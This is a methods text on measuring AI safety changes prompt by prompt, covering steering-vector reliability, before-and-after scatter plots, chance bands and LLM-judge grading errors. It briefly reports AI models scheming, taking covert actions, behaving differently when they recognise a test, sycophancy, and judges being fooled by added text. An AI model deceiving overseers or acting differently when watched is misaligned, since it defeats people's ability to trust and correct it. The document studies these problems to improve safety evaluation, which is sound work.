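Research on steering vectors shows effects on individual inputs more clearly. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Early studies mostly reported average effects, but *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on each input separately. It used 40 datasets and two main models that are now old, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

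They proceeded as follows.

1. Each question had two options, A and B, one of which matched the target behaviour. In a dataset about whether a model believes that people aren't watching it, one question asks whether the model would say it can achieve more by working in secret.
2. For each training question, they recorded the model's activations once with the matching answer and once with the other answer, and subtracted one from the other. The average of these differences was the steering vector.
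3. On new questions, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to +1.5, where a negative strength pushes away from the behaviour. Each time, they recorded the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other one. (A logit is the raw score that a model computes for a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities.)
4. They fitted a straight line through the seven results. The slope of the line is the steerability. If the logit difference rises by 0.5 each time the strength rises by 0.5, the steerability is 1.

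A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that input, and Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Datasets with a strong typical effect usually had one broad cluster of slopes, while those with a weak typical effect more often had two, sometimes with one below zero. An average close to zero could therefore come from strong effects in opposite directions.

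Tan and colleagues read the logits directly from the model, so none of this spread comes from sampling outputs. But steering an input the wrong way doesn't necessarily change the answer. If steering lowers the logit difference from 4 to 3, the probability of the matching answer (counting only A and B) falls from 98% to 95%. The share of anti-steerable inputs may therefore be much higher than the share that would newly fail a safety test. "The wrong way" only means away from the behaviour the vector was meant to encourage, and some of those behaviours, such as seeking power, are unsafe.

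The layout of the question explained a large part of the variance across items in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Some datasets were easier to steer when the matching answer was A, others when it was B, and most were easier when it was "Yes" than when it was "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced the training questions between these layouts, so balancing doesn't remove the effect. A developer can check for it by asking each question in both orders. If a prompt improves in one order and gets worse in the other, the cause is probably the layout rather than the subject of the question.

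Each dataset's average steerability was similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mainly on the dataset. They also found that a vector works less well when new instructions make the model behave differently from how it behaved when they extracted the vector. This limits the use of steering vectors for safety, since developers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

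### What later steering studies added

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared the same Llama model with and without steering on 36 of these datasets. Steering moved the logit difference the wrong way for about a third of all inputs, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, such as adding instructions or examples. All seven had a positive average effect, and none was clearly more reliable than the others.

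They did find a warning sign in the training data. Each training question gives an activation difference with its own direction. When these directions were similar within a dataset, the steering vector had a larger effect and pushed fewer inputs the wrong way. When they were scattered, their average represented few of the questions well. Steering also worked better when the activations for matching and non-matching answers were far apart along the steering direction. Braun (2026) concludes in a longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that one fixed direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour.

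*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) warns, however, that a direction can distinguish a concept very well and still produce the opposite of the intended behaviour when researchers add it to the activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between the strength of steering and a measure of how directly a model's activations express a concept in its output. That measure can help a developer choose which concepts to steer, but it applies to a whole concept, so it doesn't identify which prompts will move the wrong way.

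Stronger steering affects more prompts but can make the text worse. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. The paper calls these prompts "anti-steerable", although steering does not move them in the opposite direction. A strength of 8 moved almost all of them but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

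*Genesis Steering* (2026) tested vectors that encourage refusal on 100 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for detecting needless refusals. With one vector, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 22% of the prompts at strength 2, 59% at strength 4 and 99% at strength 6. The differences between prompts almost disappeared at the highest strengths because the model refused nearly everything, so a small spread can mean that the model does badly on almost every item.

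Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues both used multiple-choice questions, while safety evaluations usually grade free text. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that steering results from multiple-choice questions don't always carry over to free text. Steering changed sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the intended direction, with an average free-text score of 1.35 when steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering towards it. Steering in either direction lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 without steering to 2.25 against refusal and 2.51 towards it. Steering in either direction also raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. A developer who had tested a refusal vector only on multiple-choice questions could therefore have wrongly expected it to increase refusals in free text, where it slightly reduced them.

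The researchers also dropped 12 of 288 sets of matched responses because at least one response in each never finished, even with a higher length limit. Seven of these failures occurred when steering against refusal and five when steering towards hallucination. The averages therefore exclude some of the prompts on which steering did the most damage.

Steering can also affect safety on prompts unrelated to its target. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered models towards or away from behaviours such as self-awareness and then tested them with jailbreaks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 12.5% on average and from 4.7% to 51.2% in the worst case. Their method removes a harmful component from the steering vector, which reduced the average to 2.3% and the worst case to 8.3%. Because Tan and colleagues had shown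 that many behaviours are hard to steer, Li and Kasneci tested only the three most steerable ones. Their results don't show whether the method also works for vectors that shift behaviour in the wrong direction on many inputs.

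## Plotting the old model against the new one

A histogram or waterfall plot shows how far each prompt's unsafe rate moved but not where it started. A difference of +0.4 can be a drop from 0.4 to 0, which solves the problem, or from 1.0 to 0.6, which still leaves most responses to that prompt unsafe. A scatter plot of the old model against the new one shows both rates for each prompt.

### One point per prompt

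The developer builds the plot as follows.

1. Draw the same number of outputs per prompt from each model, grade them all with the same judge, and calculate each prompt's two unsafe rates.
2. Draw a square with both axes running from 0 to 1. The old model's rate goes across and the new model's rate goes up.
3. Mark one point for each prompt, at (oᵢ, nᵢ).
4. Draw the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. Prompts on this line have the same unsafe rate for both models.

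A prompt on which the new model improved lies below the diagonal, and its vertical distance from the line is its per-item difference. In the running example, the average of all 200 points is (0.20, 0.14), which is 0.06 below the diagonal.

| Part of the plot | Old model | New model | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | mostly safe | mostly safe | no problem before or after |
| Lower right | mostly unsafe | mostly safe | the method worked |
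| Upper left | mostly safe | mostly unsafe | the method made the prompt worse |
| Upper right | mostly unsafe | mostly unsafe | the method didn't help enough |

Other fields use the same plot, and which side of the diagonal shows improvement depends on the measure. In *Imagery Rescripting on Guilt-Inducing Memories in OCD*, a high score means severe symptoms, so patients who improved lie below the diagonal, as do items whose unsafe rate fell. For accuracy, improvement lies above it. *Specific but not general declines in attention and executive function with aging* uses several measures of attention, and a point above the diagonal means better performance on some and worse on others. Labeling the two sides "better" and "worse" on the plot helps readers.

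### Why the plot needs repeated outputs

With one output per prompt, every rate is 0 or 1, so all the points fall on the four corners and the plot shows four dots instead of 200. Sizing each dot by its number of prompts shows the counts, but the table of four counts used for McNemar's test shows them just as well.

Ten outputs per prompt give 11 possible rates for each model and 121 possible positions, so many of the 200 prompts will share a position, especially at the lower left, where both models are always safe. Jitter, a small random shift, can separate overlapping points. The shift should be well under half a step, say 0.03 at most, and the caption should mention it because jitter can move a point across the diagonal. Drawing a single dot at each position, sized by the number of prompts there, avoids that problem. The dot's area should be proportional to the number of prompts, because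 scaling the diameter instead would give ten times the prompts a hundred times the area.

### How the three patterns look

If the developer knew the true rates, all 200 prompts in the even gain would sit at (0.20, 0.14). In the concentrated gain, 15 prompts might sit at (0.9, 0.1), far into the lower right, with the other 185 on the diagonal. The mixed result would have 30 prompts at (0.9, 0.1), 15 at (0.1, 0.9) and 155 on the diagonal.

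Real prompts usually start from different rates, and the scatter plot can then show a pattern that is hard to see in a list of differences. Suppose a method removes 30% of the unsafe outputs on every prompt. A prompt at 0.9 falls to 0.63, and a prompt at 0.1 falls to 0.07. A histogram would show widely varying differences, as if the method affected some prompts far more than others. On the scatter plot, the points form a straight line from the lower left corner with a slope of 0.7, which shows that the method has the same proportional effect on every prompt.

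With ten outputs per prompt, the single point for the even gain spreads into a cloud on both sides of the diagonal, mostly between 0 and 0.4 on both axes. The groups of prompts that moved by 0.8 also scatter but are still easy to see.

### A band for chance changes

To judge single points, the developer can shade the region around the diagonal that random outputs could explain. If both models have the same unsafe rate p on a prompt and each gives K independent outputs, the difference between the two measured rates has the standard error

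SE = √(2p(1 − p)/K)

The band extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the diagonal. With ten outputs per model, it has these widths.

| Unsafe rate | Standard error | Difference needed to leave the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The band is widest in the middle of the plot and narrows to a point at the two corners, so two parallel lines would be too close together in the middle or too far apart near the corners. Halving the band's width takes four times as many outputs. For a point off the diagonal, the developer can use the average of its two rates as p.

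The band uses a normal approximation, so it is slightly too narrow for ten outputs. A fall from 0.7 to 0.2 lies outside it, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.07. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gives p = 0.02. Near zero, a fall from 0.4 to 0 also lies outside the band, but gives p = 0.09, while a fall from 0.5 to 0 gives p = 0.03. Colouring each point by its exact p-value is safer than relying on the edge of the band.

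A prompt whose point lies inside the band may still have changed. In the even gain, about six prompts would fall below the band and one above it, leaving 193 inside. But with ten outputs per prompt, the average change of 6 points is about five times its standard error. The band helps find prompts with large changes, while the average is much better at detecting a small change shared by all the prompts.

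### The old model against itself

The developer should also plot the old model's two runs against each other and place this plot beside the real one. Unlike the calculated band, the plot of the two old runs doesn't assume that the outputs are independent. If all 200 prompts have an unsafe rate of 0.20, about six will land outside the band by chance, three on each side. Fifteen points far into the upper left of the real plot would clearly need an explanation.

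Both runs need as many outputs as the real comparison. If a developer splits ten old outputs into two sets of five, the cloud of points will be about 1.4 times too wide, and real changes will look like noise.

Medical statisticians use the same control when they compare two instruments. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, twice with a large meter and twice with a small one. They compared each meter with itself as well as with the other. Two readings from the large meter usually differed by less than 43 litres per minute, and two from the small meter by less than 56. They point out that if an instrument's own readings vary a lot, even a perfect replacement won't agree with it.

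The average difference between two runs of the same model should be close to zero. If it isn't, Bland and Altman advise against using the data to assess repeatability, because taking the measurement may have altered the result. With language models, a cloud of points off the diagonal suggests something else changed between the runs, such as the provider's software.

### Why the cloud tilts

Even with an unchanged model, the cloud doesn't follow the diagonal exactly, because of regression to the mean.

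Suppose the prompts' true unsafe rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If x of a prompt's ten outputs were unsafe in the first run, its expected unsafe rate in the second is (x + 1)/12. A prompt with ten unsafe outputs out of ten drops to 0.92 on average, and one with none rises to 0.08. The plotted points follow a line with a slope of 0.83, flatter than the diagonal. A developer could mistake this for the safety method helping on the worst prompts and doing slight harm on the best ones. With one output per prompt, the slope would be only 0.33.

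Noise can flatten the cloud of points, but so can a method that improves results most on the worst prompts. Plotting two runs of the old model against each other helps to separate the two causes, because any flattening in that plot comes from noise alone.

The tilt is more obvious if the developer plots each prompt's difference against its old rate to see where the method helps most. If two runs vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, the first run minus the second has a correlation of √((1 − ρ)/2) with the first. In the example, ρ is 0.83, so the correlation is 0.29 even though nothing changed.

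In *Comparing methods of measurement* (1995), Bland and Altman showed this with 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, one from the arm and one from the finger. The finger reading minus the arm reading fell as the arm reading rose (a correlation of −0.14) but increased with the finger reading (+0.44). Both correlations were statistically significant, but they support opposite conclusions.

### Plotting the difference against the mean

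Their solution is to plot the difference between the two measurements against their average. For a safety test, the horizontal axis is (oᵢ + nᵢ)/2 and the vertical axis is oᵢ − nᵢ. This effectively rotates the scatter plot so that the diagonal becomes a horizontal line at zero, with improvements above it. Noise in the old rate no longer produces a tilt if both sets of rates vary by the same amount.

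The turned plot also makes disagreement easier to see. In the breathing study, the two meters had a correlation of 0.94 and the points lay close to the diagonal. Bland and Altman calculated the limits of agreement, which are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. The small meter could read about 80 litres per minute below the large one or 76 above it, a gap too wide for medical use. A high correlation doesn't show that two sets of results agree. If a safety method halved every prompt's unsafe rate, the old and new rates would still have a correlation of 1.

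This plot has three drawbacks for unsafe rates. The first is that the limits of agreement assume the differences are roughly normal. In the concentrated gain, the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.21, so the limits run from −0.35 to +0.47, which wrongly suggests that some prompts got much worse.

The average also limits how large the difference can be, so all the points lie inside a diamond. For example, a prompt with an average rate of 0.1 can't have changed by more than 0.2. If the new model is almost always safe, the average is about half the old rate, and the points line up along the diamond's upper left edge whatever the old rates were. The original scatter plot is easier to read in that case.

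Finally, a method that removes the same proportion of unsafe outputs for every prompt produces a real tilt, because the new rates vary less than the old ones. Bland and Altman recommend taking logarithms when differences grow with the size of the measurement. But this doesn't work for prompts with an unsafe rate of zero, because zero has no logarithm, and safety tests usually contain many such prompts.

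### Before-and-after plots in psychotherapy

Psychologists use before-and-after scatter plots to see which patients improved during therapy. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, plotted the marital satisfaction of 30 couples before therapy against their satisfaction after it. High scores are good here, so couples who improved lie above the diagonal. A shaded band marks changes of up to about 10 points, which measurement error could explain. One couple's score fell from 80 to 60.5, which puts them well below the band.

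The width of the band comes from the reliable change index:

RC = (score after − score before)/S_diff

S_diff = √2 × SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores before treatment. The reliability r measures how consistent repeated measurements are, where 1 is perfect consistency. Jacobson and Truax give an example with an SD of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80, so S_diff is 4.74. A patient whose score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 15/4.74, or 3.16. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable change.

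They also drew a horizontal line at the score that separates distressed couples from others. Of the 30 couples, 33% improved reliably and crossed the line, 30% improved reliably without crossing it, and 37% did neither. A developer can draw a similar line at the highest acceptable unsafe rate, say 0.1. A prompt whose unsafe rate falls from 0.9 to 0.3 has improved by more than chance would explain, but it still fails three times in ten. *A proposal for the assessment of replication of effects* also adds a vertical line to identify cases that had already reached the desired level before the treatment.

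The index relies on assumptions that suit questionnaires better than counts of unsafe outputs. Blampied (2022) explains in *Reliable change and the reliable change index* that the index treats measurement errors as normally distributed. The index also uses the same S_diff for everyone. *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (2025) explains that, under these assumptions, 95% of people with no true change will stay within the threshold.

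The choice of reliability figure matters too. Evans (2019), in *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)*, notes that consistency among a questionnaire's items is almost always higher than agreement between two sittings, so using the consistency figure makes more people count as changed. A developer can likewise estimate reliability by splitting one batch of outputs in half or by running the model again on another day. McAleavey (2021), in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, argues that researchers often miscalculate the index and that it misses many real changes.

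### Cacioli's test of two model updates

Cacioli applied the index to language models in April 2026, treating each exam question as a patient and its ten answers as repeated measurements. He compared accuracy, not safety, before and after the Llama update described earlier, and between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Both comparisons used the same 2,000 questions, with the same exclusions.

| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
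|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions left | 952 | 652 |
| Improved | 321 (34%) | 306 (47%) |
| Got worse | 270 (28%) | 254 (39%) |
| Change needed to count | 0.167 | 0.107 |

On his scatter plots, the changed questions spread far from the diagonal on both sides. Most of the questions that changed for Llama did not change for Qwen. Across the 431 questions left in both comparisons, the correlation between the two models' changes was only 0.11.

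However, the thresholds are too low for many of these questions. For Llama, a question that goes from four correct answers out of ten to six counts as reliably improved, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.66. If both models have a true accuracy of 0.5 on a question, two sets of ten answers differ by at least 0.2 about half the time, so a rule meant to give 5% false alarms would give about 50%. Cacioli acknowledges that a model designed for counts would handle this better, but he considers his single threshold cautious because separate thresholds for easy and hard questions flagged even more changes. His threshold can't be cautious for questions near 0.5, where random sampling alone requires a threshold of about 0.44.

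The Llama counts also conflict with other figures in the paper. The 321 improvements and 270 losses add up to 591. Elsewhere the paper gives rates of 11.0% improved and 10.3% worse out of 2,000, which come to 220 and 206, or 426 in total.

Two different thresholds would explain the conflict. According to the paper, lasting differences between questions account for 78% of the variance in Llama 3's single answers and 73.5% in Llama 3.1's. The rest is random, which implies a threshold of about 0.21 for averages of ten answers, instead of 0.167. Accuracy moves in steps of 0.1, so a change of two answers in ten exceeds the lower threshold but not the higher one. For Qwen, both calculations give a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2, and the counts agree.

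Cacioli checked his counts by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. He reports that three of the four counts exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. Llama's 321 improvements and 270 losses were both above the 95th percentile of 229, and Qwen's 306 improvements were just above its 95th percentile of 299. Qwen's 254 losses were within the range chance could produce.

This check is weaker than it looks. The limits of 229 and 299 are almost exactly what you would get if a fair coin decided the direction of each of 426 and 560 changed questions, respectively. Improvements and losses can't both exceed such a limit, because it is more than half of the total. The Llama result therefore seems to come from comparing counts from the lower threshold with a limit from the higher one. The counts that belong with the limit of 229 are 220 and 206, both below it. Shuffling in this way also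 tests only whether one direction dominates, not whether more questions changed than chance would produce.

The sizes of the changes are better evidence. Of Qwen's 560 changed questions, 84.3% moved by at least 0.4, so at most 88 moved by less. That means at least 166 of the 254 losses were drops of 0.4 or more. If no question had really got harder for the new model, chance would produce at most about 38 such drops on average. Many of Qwen's losses are therefore real. The same calculation for Llama gives at least 81 large drops against at most about 55 by chance, a much narrower margin.

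Cacioli also compared the Llama results with single answers at temperature zero. On 1,997 questions, the single answers showed 329 changes, but 83 of those (25%) were not reliable changes according to the index. The single answers also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 changes the index found. For example, if a model's accuracy on a question rises from 0.1 to 0.4, it will often still give the wrong answer at temperature zero.

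The 25% is a share of the flagged questions, although the abstract describes it as a share of the unchanged ones. Only about 5% of the questions that the index classed as unchanged were flagged. The index itself gives many false alarms, so these figures show how often the two methods disagree but not which one is right. Cacioli recommends at least three answers per question, which may be enough for overall reliability. But with three answers from each model, Fisher's test can't reach 0.05 for a single question, even if all three answers change.

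### When each point is a whole benchmark

Some before-and-after plots and tables look like item-by-item comparisons but have one entry per benchmark or per model, as in the waterfall plots by Han and Takahashi. In such plots, a point below the diagonal means that an average fell, and a chance band calculated for single prompts doesn't apply.

Harmfulness can also rise on one benchmark and fall on another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems and measured how often its responses were harmful. By the end of fine-tuning, the rate was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. If each benchmark were plotted as one point, the two points would lie on opposite sides of the diagonal. Only a plot of individual prompts could show whether the difference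 came from a particular kind of request or from a few prompts with large changes.

A few printed examples don't fill this gap. Han and Takahashi show harmful prompts that a model complied with before their patch and refused after it, and a harmless question about Shrek that the patched model no longer refused. They say these examples only illustrate the intended effect and don't replace the results for all the models.

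An item on the plot can be a prompt or a test environment, which is a simulated situation where a model carries out a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a safety method tested in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations. With Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

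OpenAI's post gives only these averages, so it doesn't show whether any environment got worse. But the new averages limit how large any increases could be. If 180 environments count equally, o3's new rates add up to 0.72 (180 × 0.004). At most, one environment's covert action rate could have risen from 0% to 72%, or seven environments' rates from 0% to about 10%. Some increases of that size would matter, since OpenAI says rare but serious failures remained.

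The same training had a smaller effect in conversations that resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. On a plot where each point is a whole test, this point would lie much higher than the one for covert actions. OpenAI doesn't fully understand the gap but suggests that the models' awareness of being tested may partly explain it. The trained models recognised tests more often, and they took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned being tested.

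## When the grading or the outputs shift between the two models

Giving both models the same prompts cancels differences in prompt difficulty but not grading errors, because the judge grades outputs and the two models write different ones. If a safety method changes how a model phrases its answers, it can also change how often the judge is wrong.

### Constant grading errors

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the judge grades unsafe, and specificity is the share of truly safe outputs that it grades safe. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula that connects them to the measured rate:

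measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on both models. The measured unsafe rate is then 0.85 times the true rate, plus 5 points. If the true rate falls from 20% to 14%, the measured rate falls from 22% to 16.9%. The 5 points cancel in the subtraction, so the measured change is 5.1 points, or 0.85 times the real change of 6. As long as the judge does better than guessing, constant errors make an average change look smaller but can't create or reverse one.

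Judge errors distort results for single items more. Suppose two identical models are always unsafe on 40 of 200 prompts and always safe on the other 160. If the judge's errors are independent, about 22 prompts will get different grades for the two models (7 of the 40 and 15 of the 160). Churn is then 11%, even though the models are identical. Running the old model twice also produces these false changes, because the same judge grades both runs.

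### A false improvement

Suppose the true unsafe rate is 20% for both models, but the new model opens its answers with a caution. The judge correctly flags 90% of the old model's unsafe outputs but only 70% of the new model's, and it wrongly flags 5% of safe outputs from either model.

Old model: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%

New model: 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 18%

The table shows the average result the developer would get if both models were always unsafe on the same 40 of 200 prompts. The safety method appears to have reduced the unsafe rate by 4 points, although it changed only the wording.

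| Judge's grades | Prompts | Truly unsafe for both models | Truly safe for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe for both | 25.6 | 25.2 | 0.4 |
| Fixed | 18.4 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| Newly failing | 10.4 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| Safe for both | 145.6 | 1.2 | 144.4 |

A larger test makes this worse. With 18 fixed and 10 newly failing prompts, McNemar's test gives p = 0.18. With 2,000 prompts, the expected counts are 184 and 104, and p is about 0.000002. A second run of the old model doesn't reveal the problem either, since its answers have no cautions.

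A judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can also make one look less safe than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The rates differ because the judge catches more of the second system's unsafe outputs (90% against 76%) and wrongly flags more of its safe ones (30% against 16%). In a real case they cite, Claude 2.1 had a way of responding safely that two judges often graded as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

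Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used exam answers with known solutions to measure how much a judge's accuracy can differ between models. The same judge graded biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect grading, was 0.094 for Gemma's answers and 0.382 for Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's grades put it 12.7 points behind. Two unrelated models probably differ more in style than one model does before and after a safety method. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on other models and on models with added defences.

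### Correcting the measured rates

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned round:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, using error rates estimated from outputs whose true grades are known. The developer needs separate error rates for each model. In the example with cautions, correcting the new model's result with its own error rates gives (0.18 − 0.05)/0.65 = 20%, which is right. Using the old model's error rates instead gives (0.18 − 0.05)/0.85 = 15.3%, which increases the false improvement from 4 points to 4.7.

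Fiedler's biology data show the same effect on a larger scale. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates moved the estimate from 12.7 points in the wrong direction to 33. With separate error rates, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Another method starts from the hand-graded average and uses the judge only to refine it. It got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, researchers should weaken their claims instead of looking for a better formula.

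### How much style affects a judge

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 graded responses in other styles. Human graders of the rewritten versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. But when the responses were rewritten to read like stories, the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the unsafe ones, up from 12%. That drop in sensitivity is slightly larger than the one in the worked example, though it was measured on only 50 unsafe responses. WildGuard's misses rose from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 4% to 2%. Turning the responses into bullet points made little difference to any judge.

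Rewriting can change the content slightly. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this by leaving 600 replies unchanged and adding fixed text before or after them. They tried nine such texts on eight judges. A plain disclaimer changed at most 2.8% of any judge's correct "unsafe" grades to "safe". In the worked example, a loss of that size would lower the judge's sensitivity from 90% to about 87.5% and create a false improvement of only half a point.

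The most misleading added text changed 19.9% of the correct "unsafe" grades from one judge, GPT-4o-mini, and reduced the share of harmful replies it caught from 97% to 78%. Grading each reply three times and taking the majority only reduced the first figure to 18.2%, but a shorter grading prompt that told the same model to ignore tone and look only for harmful content reduced it to 1.7%. Another added text changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct grades. No text changed more than 1.2% of the grades from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is less than that judge's own variation between identical runs.

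A more cautious style could also make a new model look less safe. With a plain disclaimer before each reply, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten harmful replies that it had missed without the disclaimer, and it still flagged all the ones it had flagged before.

Preference comparisons have the same weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked eleven language models which of two answers was safer. Adding an apology to one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 points, though with one judge it fell by 8 points. A panel of three judges with opposing biases was less sensitive to such additions, but the apology still had some effect.

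### Disagreement on single items

Judges also disagree about unaltered outputs. Zhou and colleagues tested eight judges, and all eight gave the same grade to only 55.5% of the original replies. One judge was a simple keyword search, which lowers that figure. But even the two that agreed most often, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, differed on 5.8% of replies. On 200 prompts that would be about 12 items, as many as the net gain in the running example.

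Two judges can therefore produce similar averages but different lists of fixed and newly failing prompts. Comparing the lists takes little effort and shows which changes depend on the choice of judge. Judges that agree can still be wrong, because they may favor the same style. Judges also often disagree with people. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, they matched the majority of three human raters on only 62% to 71% of comparisons.

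### Fine-tuned models that answer with one letter

A safety method or other training can also damage the outputs so badly that the grades become meaningless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the National Research Council Canada, fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets. The models were Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 and 8 billion. The datasets covered general instructions, maths problems, science questions with written reasoning, multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ).

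Each model answered 1,840 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, XSTest and two parts of BeaverTails before and after training. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise harmful text, graded the answers. After training on ARC, the share of answers graded unsafe rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

The apparent collapse in safety in these figures includes many meaningless answers that Llama Guard graded as unsafe. Training on ARC had taught the models to answer with a single letter, and they often did so on the safety prompts too. After training on BoolQ, one Llama model answered "FALSE" to a request for help with destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard graded that as unsafe too. In an item-by-item comparison, a prompt that went from a clear refusal to a stray letter would count as newly failing.

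The unsafe rate can also fall, as it did for the smaller Qwen model, from 27.0% to 5.2% after training on BoolQ. If many of the model's answers were a bare "True" or "False", the fall doesn't show that it had learned to refuse.

The same problem can exaggerate the benefit of a safety method. The researchers also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the trained weights to preserve the original model's safety behaviour. For the smallest Llama model trained on ARC, the unsafe rate was 10.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.1% with the safest SafeLoRA version. SafeLoRA also made the Llama models' answers more coherent, so part of the drop may have come from the judge misclassifying fewer broken answers.

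The conclusion depended on the judge even for a dataset with ordinary written answers. The researchers compared Llama Guard with a second judge that checks whether a response complies with the request. During training on general instructions, the smallest Llama model's harmfulness score fell between the first and last pass through the data, while its compliance score rose overall. A response can comply with part of a request without being harmful, so developers should decide whether they want to measure harmfulness or compliance before comparing models.

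### Regrading by hand without knowing the model

To find out whether the judge treats both models alike, the developer can have people regrade some of the outputs.

1. Run the judge again on all outputs from both models, in one session and in random order. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) warns that providers sometimes change hosted models without notice, so stored grades for the old model may come from what is in effect a different judge.
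2. Sort the items into the four cells of the two-by-two table (safe for both models, fixed, newly failing, unsafe for both).
3. Pick items at random from every cell and take both models' outputs for each.
4. Remove anything that identifies the model, shuffle the outputs, and give them to people who don't know which model or cell they came from. Have two people grade some of the same outputs to see how often they agree.
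5. Scale up the results for each cell. If the developer regraded 30 of 150 items in a cell, each one stands for five. Adding the cells gives an estimate of each model's true unsafe rate and of the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that model.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar check, mixing 100 replies whose grade had changed with 45 controls. The annotators confirmed that 90 of the 100 changes were judge errors. In the other ten, the original benchmark label was wrong. The check was only partly blind. One of the researchers graded all 145 items, and the independent annotator, who didn't know which were controls, saw only 40 of them.

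People may still recognise the new model by its cautions. The developer can test the effect of style by adding the new model's usual opening to the old model's outputs and running the judge again. Any systematic change in the grades comes from the opening, since the rest of the text is the same. Zhou and colleagues recommend publishing such results next to the safety score.

A small sample can miss a real difference in how well the judge grades the two models. With 40 truly unsafe outputs from each model, the difference in the judge's sensitivity has a standard error of about 9 points, so even the 20-point gap in the worked example would be barely detectable. In Fiedler's maths data, the judge's performance didn't differ significantly between the two models, but its grades still put them 4.6 points apart when they were almost equally accurate.

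### Why the changed items aren't enough

Regrading only the fixed and newly failing items takes little work. In the worked example, it would expose the false improvement, because there was no real change on any of the roughly 29 prompts whose results changed.

Regrading only the items whose grade changed can't find real changes that the judge missed. Suppose the new model also becomes unsafe on 20 of the 160 prompts that were safe before. Its true unsafe rate is now 30%, up from 20%, but the measured rate rises only from 22% to 24.5%. Regrading every changed item would find about 14 of the 20 new failures. The other six would have the same grade for both models, and nearly all of them would be in the "safe for both" cell.

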